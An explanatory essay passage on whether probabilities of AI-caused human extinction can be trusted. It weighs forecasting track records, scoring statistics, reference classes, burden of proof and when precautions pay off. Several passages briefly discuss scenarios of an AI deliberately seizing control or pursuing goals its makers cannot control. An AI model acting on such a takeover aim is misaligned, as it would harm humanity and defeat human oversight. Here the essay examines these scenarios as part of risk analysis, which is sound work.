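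The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will be good evidence about which group understood the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence about which group is right about extinction.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody can measure people's skill at forecasting human extinction from AI, even by scoring many of their forecasts on other questions.

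Narayanan and Kapoor write that past cases, like the accident records that insurers use, or a reliable theory could justify a probability. Scientists can use both to estimate the risk from a giant asteroid, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and physics connects an impact's size to its frequency and effects. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI extinction has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so estimates of it are guesses.

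Critics of these forecasts point out that they vary widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, which is below the median superforecaster's estimate. The written explanations were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. For example, some forecasters suggested that AI might cool the Earth to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

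Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record isn't enough reason to trust a forecast that the forecaster can't explain. If someone with a superb record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, they say, nobody should start expecting aliens. The Cosmos Institute essay *Not Even Wrong* similarly claims that good calibration on elections "tells us nothing" about a forecast of an unprecedented event.

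A good record on near-term questions is evidence that a forecaster revises their beliefs sensibly and keeps their probabilities consistent, which helps with any forecast, including forecasts of catastrophe. In Tetlock's 25-year study, the specialists who forecast the spread of nuclear weapons best also gave the most consistent estimates of the risk of nuclear war over ten and 100 years. But these habits can't replace missing evidence, and two careful forecasters who start from different comparisons, as the sceptical and worried groups did, can both be consistent and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

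Reciprocal scoring doesn't solve the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor say it works only if extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way of predicting each other. The first condition may fail because there is little evidence to study. The second may fail too, because the institute has published the medians from 2022 and future participants can predict that others will stay near them.

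### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a statistical argument about how well exaggerated fears of rare events show up in accuracy scores. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always knows an event's true probability and reports it. G does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

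F is clearly better, but how many forecasts would it take to have a 95% chance that F's score is ahead? Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is about a hundred million with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks. (Their figures are rough. With the constant factors that they leave out, the logarithmic figure is nearer two billion.)

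The numbers are so large because F and G forecast *different* events. One will have had more surprises than the other, so any difference between their scores is almost all luck. If they answer the same questions, they have the same surprises. They also give identical forecasts whenever the true probability is above 1%, so 99% of the questions add nothing to the difference between their scores.

The calculation for the same questions is fairly short. Let ε be G's minimum of 1% and *p* the true probability. When *p* is below ε, F's lead over G on the logarithmic score is ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)) if the event doesn't happen, which is about ε − *p*. If the event does happen, F's "lead" is ln(*p*/ε), a negative number, because G had given it a higher probability. Averaged over all questions, F's lead per question is:

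∫₀^ε [*p* ln(*p*/ε) + ε − *p*] d*p* = −ε²/4 + ε²/2 = ε²/4

The variance of the lead, which measures how much luck affects it, comes almost entirely from the events that happen:

∫₀^ε *p* [ln(*p*/ε)]² d*p* = ε²/4

After *N* questions, F's total lead is *N*ε²/4 on average, and its standard deviation is √*N* × ε/2. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the average is 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

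*N*ε²/4 = 1.645 × √*N* × ε/2, so *N* = (3.29/ε)² ≈ 10.8/ε²

If ε is 1%, this is about 108,000 questions. For the Brier score, the average lead is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, which gives 8.1/ε², or 81,000 questions for the same ε.

F and G need far fewer questions if every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%. Only about one in a hundred of the 108,000 questions made any difference, so leaving out the rest reduces the number to about 1,080.

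| What F and G forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events (Narayanan and Kapoor) | About 100,000,000 | About 1,000,000,000,000 |
| The same events, with any probability | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same events, all below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The last row is slightly too low because the formula assumes that F's total lead follows a bell curve, which is a rough approximation when only about five of the 1,080 events would happen. Counting those events directly gives F a 93% chance of being ahead on the logarithmic score after 1,080 questions, and 95% after about 1,400.

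So researchers can detect someone who exaggerates rare risks, and they may not need a rival forecaster to do it. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, either their estimates are too high or a result with about a one in 20 chance has occurred.

A typical forecasting record can't show how well someone forecasts rare events, because it contains too few questions about them. The organisers of the tournament that produced the superforecasters picked questions for which a reasonable forecast was between 10% and 90%. Someone could answer thousands of these without revealing how they judge events with a probability below 1%. For a thousand questions about rare events to be a good test, they would also have to be roughly independent, but a single world crisis could trigger many coups, wars and bank failures at once.

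Testing forecasts of smaller probabilities takes more questions. F would need about 108,000 questions about events rarer than one in 10,000 to detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below that. So a thousand questions could show that someone says 1% too readily, but not whether the same person can tell a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

F and G also differ in only one way, while real forecasters make many other mistakes that would obscure the comparison. And a forecaster who exaggerates the risk of coups might still be right about AI. Using the same questions for both forecasters makes the statistical problem much easier, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that AI extinction is too unlike anything forecasters have been scored on.

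### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are inflated. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then spend their time with others who agree. Within the AI safety community, they say, giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment. The forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, which attracts people who worry about extinction.

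The tournament's sample gives this some support. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. LEAP's experts include economists and industry leaders as well as AI scientists. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), they put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2% in 2026, while the tournament's AI experts had put it at 5% in 2022. The difference is probably due in large part to who was on each panel, since it would be surprising if four years of unexpectedly fast progress had made the same people less worried.

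This kind of selection makes agreement within the field weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the higher figure is wrong. Some people join a field because its arguments convinced them, and those arguments may be good. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave aside possible reasons for *underestimating* the risk, because they think the burden of proof is on people who use high estimates to justify restrictions. That may be a sensible rule for governments, but someone who wants to know the risk has to consider reasons for both overestimates and underestimates. The sceptics' starting point, that the world usually changes slowly, is one possible source of underestimates.

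Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason based on scoring. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty, so they say that forecasters who are unsure do best to report the high end of their range. They explain more precisely in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the average of the range. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 3.4%, far above the middle value of 0.1%, but it is the correct probability for someone with those beliefs, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration. This incentive also can't have directly affected the tournament's forecasts for 2100, because those used reciprocal scoring.

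Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody's record is informative about AI extinction. They then say that anyone who does use these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found that trained forecasters outperform experts. This is inconsistent, since that research was about other kinds of question. The 2025 scoring, which came out after their essay, weakened the claim further, because the two groups were equally accurate overall and the experts were better on AI.

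### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who analysed data for the tournament and later worked at Metaculus, argues in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that everyone makes claims about the future. She says those who call the risk "negligible" are also forecasting, only more vaguely. She thinks track records on AI progress can help show whose picture of AI is right. If someone is constantly surprised by how fast AI improves, people should be slower to believe them when they dismiss it as hype.

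She gives an example of how numbers can help two people understand a disagreement. One puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the other at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given this a 1% chance and now raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%.

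The first person's numbers are inconsistent. If they gave the attack a 1% chance, and would put extinction at one in a thousand after it, then their original estimate of extinction should have been at least 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times what they said. The error supports Hickman's case for using numbers, because nobody could have found it if the two people had said "negligible" and "serious".

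Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Hickman that people who have predicted AI milestones well are likely to predict more of them well. But the institute's studies don't support her further claim that these people are also likely to judge the danger well. Accurate participants in the tournament had no distinctive view of the risk, and the people in the follow-up study mostly agreed about near-term progress.

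The cyberattack example suggests that questions on which the two sides sharply disagree would help. An attack that one side considers 80 times as likely as the other does would be strong evidence for that side if it happened, and its absence would be some evidence for the sceptic. The follow-up study included an eight-week search for such questions, and one of the best it produced would close about 5% of the gap. There may be better ones, and the institute has invited readers to suggest them.

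### Scoring smaller disasters

Researchers can also ask about harms that are large but survivable, so that people can later check the forecasts. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, so they don't doubt extinction because they think AI is harmless. Harford (2026) suggests in *The problem with P(doom)* that we might learn something about larger risks from losses on this scale.

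How much small AI disasters can help us predict large ones depends on whether both have the same causes. Small asteroid impacts help us predict large ones because the same physics governs both. LEAP's forecasters mostly expected the smaller AI disasters to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Counting these could improve estimates of how likely AI is to cause a much larger disaster of the same kind, but would be less useful for estimating the chance that an AI deliberately seizes control.

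AI systems could make it practical to ask thousands of questions about rare events. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute already uses a group of them to forecast disasters of different sizes. According to Harford, their forecasts of the chance that AI will kill about a billion people are less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

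Alexander says that researchers still need to learn how far this skill extends to less traditional questions. Good forecasters have done unusually badly on questions about AI. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in September it seems to have solved one. The institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations, to see whether they can predict how changing a single decision affects the game. Researchers can replay the same game as often as they like, so they can find out how likely an outcome was. This could also show whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of events that happen in one game out of a thousand.

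## If no forecast can be trusted, should AI development go ahead or hold back?

Even if nobody can forecast what advanced AI will do, governments and companies must still decide whether to keep building it. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that they should keep building it.

Cowen argues that nobody had any real idea what would follow when Gutenberg started printing, or when people began using fire and fossil fuels. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen thinks that anyone who could rerun history would still choose to have the printing press. He accepts that people can predict the short-term effects of such inventions, though imperfectly, but says that nobody, including Yudkowsky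 and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, can predict further ahead.

Cowen also explains why careful people end up frightened. It is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a whole society will adapt, so people who reason about the future from scratch get gloomier the longer they go on. They also talk themselves into an "illusion of predictability". He instead recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario, including extinction from AI, as a distant possibility.

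Cowen argues that holding back on AI would not spare Americans from radical uncertainty. Most living Americans have known only American dominance and slow technological change, and he expects that period to end whatever they do about AI. He gives this answer to the objection that nobody should board a plane without knowing whether it can land. Since Americans will face the uncertainty anyway, he thinks they should at least get something in return, such as cheap intelligence, help with other threats to humanity, and a longer lead over China. He still supports work on making AI safe and has funded some. In a May 2023 interview, announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he added that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that is far from certain.

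### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, reduces Cowen's argument to the claim that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He says people made the same mistake about when human-level AI would arrive. They assumed it was far off because they didn't know the date, but an unknown date sometimes turns out to be soon.

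Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but people wouldn't conclude from this that the ship was harmless. He rejects two ways of getting from "we don't know" to "it's unlikely". The first is to count scenarios. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, traders or long dead, and if they kill everyone in only one of a hundred possibilities, the risk might seem to be 1%. But anyone could halve that figure by thinking of another hundred harmless stories. The second is to treat whatever lacks proof as false. Early in the Covid pandemic, some doctors told people to relax because there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans, although there was also no evidence that it didn't.

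The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Cowen's treatment of catastrophe as one specific scenario among many. He thinks an AI much more capable than people could take control of the future in many different ways, most of them bad for humanity, so the danger could be real even if every detailed story is wrong. This is a good reply, because an outcome can be likely even when each specific version of it is unlikely. An 80-year-old, for example, is very unlikely to die of a given cause on a given day, but very likely to die within 30 years. Mowshowitz also replied, about the plane, that people who will have to fly eventually can still work on making it safer before they board.

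Another of his arguments is much weaker. He says a true agnostic should consider all possible arrangements of matter, most of which contain nothing that people value. This repeats the mistake of counting stories about aliens. Most arrangements of bricks aren't houses, but builders don't arrange bricks at random, and AI companies don't design their systems at random either. One of his readers drew a more sensible conclusion, that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

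### What Cowen's defenders can say

Alexander's two-step summary is unfair to Cowen, who expects a lot of bad disruption and never says that everything will be fine. It also leaves out his claim that holding back is just as unpredictable as going ahead. If nobody can foresee the long-term results of either choice, those results give no reason to prefer one, and the decision depends on effects that people can foresee, such as better medicine and cheaper software over the next few years. This argument does not rely on catastrophe being unlikely.

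The argument from agnosticism needs the unknowns on each side to balance, as they do in Ord and colleagues' example of a falling pencil. With AI, people have described specific dangers on both sides. Development could be fatal, but so could delay, if an AI that nobody built would have prevented a pandemic or a nuclear war. Someone who trusts no forecast can't show that these dangers are equal.

Cowen also makes several long-range forecasts. He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, thinks it may prolong American dominance, and rules out an international agreement to slow down. If nobody can predict the effects of a radical technology beyond the short term, these forecasts can't be trusted either. A consistent agnostic would doubt both the forecast that going ahead will turn out well and the forecast that it will end in disaster.

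A better defence comes from an entrant in an Open Philanthropy essay contest on AI risk, who drew on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume thought people learn what causes what only from experience, and warned against connecting "too long a chain of consequences". Nobody has any experience of superintelligence, so an argument about it with eight or nine steps deserves little confidence, however neat it looks. The entrant asked only that people widen their range of estimates and give more weight to experiments on real AI systems.

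This is good advice, but it also counts against confident reassurance. A commenter on the essay pointed out that being open to new evidence limits how low an estimate can go. Someone who thinks there is at least a 10% chance that later evidence will justify a risk estimate of 5% or more must already put the risk at 0.5% (10% of 5%) or more.

Another commenter concluded that we need to build more powerful AI to find out how dangerous it is. People can learn this way from failures they survive, but not from extinction, so an empiricist has to rely on evidence from weaker systems and judge how far it applies to stronger ones.

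Cowen has also complained that in about 20 years of serious discussion, nobody had produced a formal model of existential risk from AI. His critics listed several models, but these mainly covered when powerful AI would arrive and how quickly it would improve, so they don't really answer him. Still, if a good model would change his mind, he must think some predictions about AI's long-term effects are worth having.

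### Inventions or successor species?

Someone who rejects a forecast as worthless goes back to their prior. For AI, people disagree about that prior too, because different reference classes give opposite base rates.

Alexander gives two examples. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture, and none killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0%. But a more intelligent human species has also succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, and by his account the earlier species died out each time, so the base rate is about 100%. He reports that users of the online forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

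Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to turn such counts into probabilities. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next case at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). No extinctions from 100 inventions gives 1/102, or about 1%. Twelve extinctions from 12 successions gives 13/14, or about 93%. Someone who is 95% sure that AI belongs with the inventions, and gives the other 5% to the species, gets 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 93%, or about 5.6%. Someone who is evenly split gets 47%. The result depends almost entirely on how much weight each class deserves, and counting more inventions or species won't reveal that.

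Both comparisons have problems. Inventions like the printing press couldn't make plans of their own, which is the feature of advanced AI that worries people most. But early humans, unlike AI developers, didn't design their successors or train them to be helpful, and some early species may have evolved into their successors rather than being killed off by them. People who compare AI to the printing press therefore need to argue that it will remain a tool, while those who compare it to *Homo sapiens* need to argue that it will have goals its makers can't control.

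Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock on an easier case, the 2015 question of whether Greece would leave the euro. Forecasters could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. They could try all three and hope that the answers were fairly close, but for AI the answers are 1% and 93%.

Giving every unknown a 50% chance doesn't solve the problem. Alexander says 50% is right for a question like "are bloxors greeblic?", where the words mean nothing, but it fails as a general rule. This century, AI might wipe out humanity, help a dictator to rule the world permanently, or bring lasting freedom and prosperity. At most one of these can happen, but the rule gives them a total probability of 150%. The rule also gives inconsistent answers for different periods. A 50% chance of extinction in each decade implies 99.9% over a century,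 but applying the rule directly to the century gives 50%. Alexander himself put the risk from AI at 33%, based on what he thought he knew.

Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Yudkowsky's record, has suggested a lower starting point. He thinks it can be reasonable to give a possible threat to humanity something like a 10% chance on first hearing of it, before anyone understands it well. If 10% is right, thorough investigation should show such threats to be unreal about nine times in ten. Garfinkel also notes that the existential risks people worry about most tend to be the hardest to analyse. Cowen's side has a fair point here, since some of the worry may come from ignorance that research would remove, but 10% is still a high risk until someone does that research.

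### Who has to justify their numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different objection, which is to governments using these probabilities to justify restrictions. They argue that a government that restricts what people can do owes them an explanation, unlike someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby, because in a liberal democracy the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download, for example, would hurt many people and companies to guard against a speculative danger. They therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. They don't object to private companies using risk estimates in their own decisions.

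Anders Sandberg writes, on the blog where he published *Don't Worry*, that people facing an uncertain danger often assume the other side has to prove its case. He argues that the burden of proof should fall on the side whose mistake would be dangerous. He accepts that some risks are too unlikely to bother with, but says that people need good reasons to dismiss a risk this way and that uncertainty doesn't count as one.

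Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that contested beliefs can't justify restricting people is a sensible protection against governments that invoke invented dangers. But the rule is also awkward for AI companies, because reasonable people can reject the belief that superintelligence will be safe, and a company that builds it exposes them to the risk without their consent. It isn't clear why a contested belief could justify that if it can't justify a restriction.

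Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, also objected that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is a forecast about extinction, so by their own standards governments shouldn't rely on it. Another reader replied that restrictions might have enormous downsides, which is true but also needs a forecast to support it.

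Commentators often describe only one of the choices as risky. Thayer, in *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous*, calls doing nothing "a very risky gamble". AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns of the risk of slowing the experimentation that made America the leader in AI. Both risks are real, so pointing out one doesn't settle what to do.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing what they see as the median outcome and haven't tried to quantify probabilities. A median isn't enough for deciding what to do about a possible catastrophe, because governments also need to prepare for much worse outcomes.

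*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives specific reasons to avoid restrictions. It argues that governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to control which models companies may release, and its demands would probably grow as AI improved. The essay also describes how the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, though encryption later made online banking possible.

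These are good arguments about whether restrictions would work and what drawbacks they would have. They don't show that the danger is small, and they are strongest for attacks that people carry out with widely available models. A rule covering only the few companies that can build the most advanced AI would be easier to enforce.

### "Ten per cent is not a remote possibility"

In early 1939, Leo Szilard heard that uranium atoms split when they absorb neutrons. He realised that this might make a chain reaction possible, and then a bomb. He asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Enrico Fermi that they should keep such work secret from Germany. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!", so he and Szilard went to ask Fermi why.

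In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Fermi put the "remote possibility" of a chain reaction at 10%. Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". He added that if he had pneumonia and a doctor told him there was a remote possibility he would die, and that it was 10%, he would get excited about it.

Rabi accepted Fermi's number but argued that whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on the consequences and what people could do about them. A 10% chance of dying of pneumonia justifies a course of treatment, even though the same chance of rain wouldn't justify cancelling a picnic.

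Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but meant opposite things by it. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and take precautions. Sandberg makes a similar distinction for AI. Assuming that nothing will work is prudent when planning a project, because the planner then allows for delays. For safety, the difficult case is one where the technology works very well and very soon.

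*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the story and adds that Fermi reconsidered. But Szilard recalled that his disagreement with Fermi began that day and lasted. Still, Fermi soon ran an experiment to find out whether splitting uranium released neutrons, which was a better response to a 10% chance than dismissing it.

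### When a precaution is worth its cost

Rabi's point can be made exact. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without a certain precaution, and *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens. The precaution costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk.

Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, people pay *C* for certain and face a remaining expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The precaution is worth taking when the second total is smaller:

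*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *r*)*L* from both sides leaves *C* < *prL*, so the precaution pays when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*rL*)

Suppose the catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and the precaution removes 10% of the risk, so *rL* is 100. The table compares the thresholds for three precautions of different costs with the 2022 tournament's median estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, which were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts.

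| Cost of the precaution | Worth taking if the risk is above | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | Take it | Take it |
| 1 | 1% | Don't | Take it |
| 10 | 10% | Don't | Don't |

The superforecasters and the experts would agree about the cheapest and the most expensive precautions, and disagree only about those that cost between 0.38 and 3 units. This range is fairly narrow, given that one estimate is eight times the other. Someone who thought each group equally likely to be right should use the average estimate, about 1.7%, and take the middle precaution.

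According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, once put the chance of AI doom at 15% and described her views as optimistic about technology. At 15%, even the most expensive precaution in the table is worth taking.

The threshold is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it, and people disagree about *L*. Some count only people alive today, while others also count the future generations who would never be born. If the loss were a million units instead of 1,000, every threshold would be a thousand times lower, and both groups should take all three precautions. If the loss were infinite, the threshold would be zero and any precaution would be justified, however burdensome. But then any precaution with a tiny chance of *causing* the catastrophe would be infinitely bad, so the formula would no longer be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against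 this kind of reasoning, which they compare to Pascal's argument for believing in God.

The share of risk removed, *r*, gets less attention than *p* but matters just as much. If a precaution removes 1% of the risk instead of 10%, *p* must be ten times higher to justify it. If it makes catastrophe more likely, no value of *p* can justify it. Many arguments against restricting AI are about *r*. Cowen thinks that if America holds back, China will build the technology instead. Mowshowitz gives an example, without endorsing the numbers, in which AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone if America builds it and a 75% chance if China does. Holding back would then increase the risk, even though the risk of going ahead is terrible. So someone can believe Yudkowsky about the danger and still oppose a particular law, and someone with a much lower estimate can support a cheap measure that works.

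Forecasters also usually give a different probability from the one the formula needs, because they allow for the precautions they expect people to take. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers illustrated this with an asteroid heading for the Earth. If everyone were sure that engineers would deflect it, the chance of an impact would be nearly zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to deflect it. The tournament's 0.38% and 3% similarly allow for whatever precautions forecasters expected. The risk without those precautions could be higher, so the table may understate the value of some of them.

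### Measures that help at any estimate

Some precautions are worth taking whether or not AI is dangerous. If a precaution has other benefits worth *B*, its threshold falls to (*C* − *B*) ÷ (*rL*), which is zero or less when those benefits cover the cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They want experts to find and fix software flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, and companies to screen orders for synthetic biology products more carefully. The best argument for these measures is that they would protect people even from hackers and terrorists who never used AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a related economic argument, that countries prepared for recurring AI accidents could do better in the long run than countries that built the best systems first.

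But a measure that helps whatever the risk may not be enough if the risk is high. If the risk is 10% and the loss is 1,000 units, the expected loss is 100. Resilience that removes 5% of that risk is well worth having, but leaves an expected loss of 95. Some of the proposed measures also depend on a forecast. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists four categories of resilience in Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals, one of which assumes that AI will remain under human control.

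In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) suggest that governments prepare to regulate AI without restricting it much yet. Governments would hire experts, require companies to share information, and give regulators flexible powers to use if a serious danger appears. Winter and Bullock dislike early restrictions because governments have been bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, America passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. But they also think doing nothing until the danger is obvious would be a mistake, because hiring people and setting up secure testing takes years.

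They admit that their plan also relies on predictions, for example that AI may become transformative and have military uses. These predictions are much weaker than a date or a probability of extinction, so more people can accept them. But their claim that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" on preparation goes too far. They argue that even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost many times over, but this depends on the size of the effect. If the risk is 3% and the loss would be 1,000 units, a programme that removed a thousandth of the risk would be worth only 0.03 units.

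Time is a harder problem. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect an AI that outperforms the best human researchers in 2027, institutions that take years to build will be ready too late.

### Waiting for evidence

Suppose a restriction costs 10 units and would remove 10% of the risk of a 1,000-unit loss. Someone who puts the risk at 3% shouldn't impose the restriction now, because it would save only 3 units on average. But suppose their 3% means a 10% chance that the risk is 30% and a 90% chance that it is zero, and that a year of research would show which. If the risk turns out to be 30%, the restriction saves 30 units and costs 10, for a gain of 20. There is a 10% chance of this, so being able to wait, learn and then act is worth 2 units. This person should pay up to 2 units for the research and for a government able to respond to it. For someone who starts at 0.38% and expects the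 research to show one of the same two results, the opportunity is worth about 0.25 units.

This assumes that the catastrophe won't happen during the year and that the restriction will work equally well afterwards. If acting a year late removes only 5% of the risk, the value of waiting falls from 2 units to 0.5. If it removes only 3%, the restriction is no longer worth imposing even at a risk of 30%, so the research can't help anyone decide whether to impose it. Waiting for more evidence is therefore good advice only when the evidence will come in time to use. Sandberg adds that information can cost too much, especially when some of what people want to know is unknowable.

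How easily people can reverse a mistake matters too. A government can lift a restriction, but a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and nobody can reverse an extinction. This favours delay when the alternatives otherwise look about equal. It isn't decisive, because restrictions also do permanent harm. Winter and Bullock think that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people by leaving them to breathe pollution from other fuels. If AI would have cured a disease, deaths from that disease during a pause are also permanent. Regulations are also hard to remove. The losses from a pause still differ from extinction, because the survivors can notice the mistake and end the pause.

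Szilard faced this kind of choice in 1939. By March, he and Fermi had both shown that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and they asked a journal to hold back their papers while they decided whether to keep the results secret. They could always publish later, but they could not undo publication. Then a French team published the same discovery. Fermi now saw no point in secrecy, while Szilard thought the French would agree to it if the Americans persisted. The head of their department decided to publish, partly because Rabi believed the secret was out, having heard that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results. Szilard had told that physicist himself, and the physicist had promised not to tell anyone.
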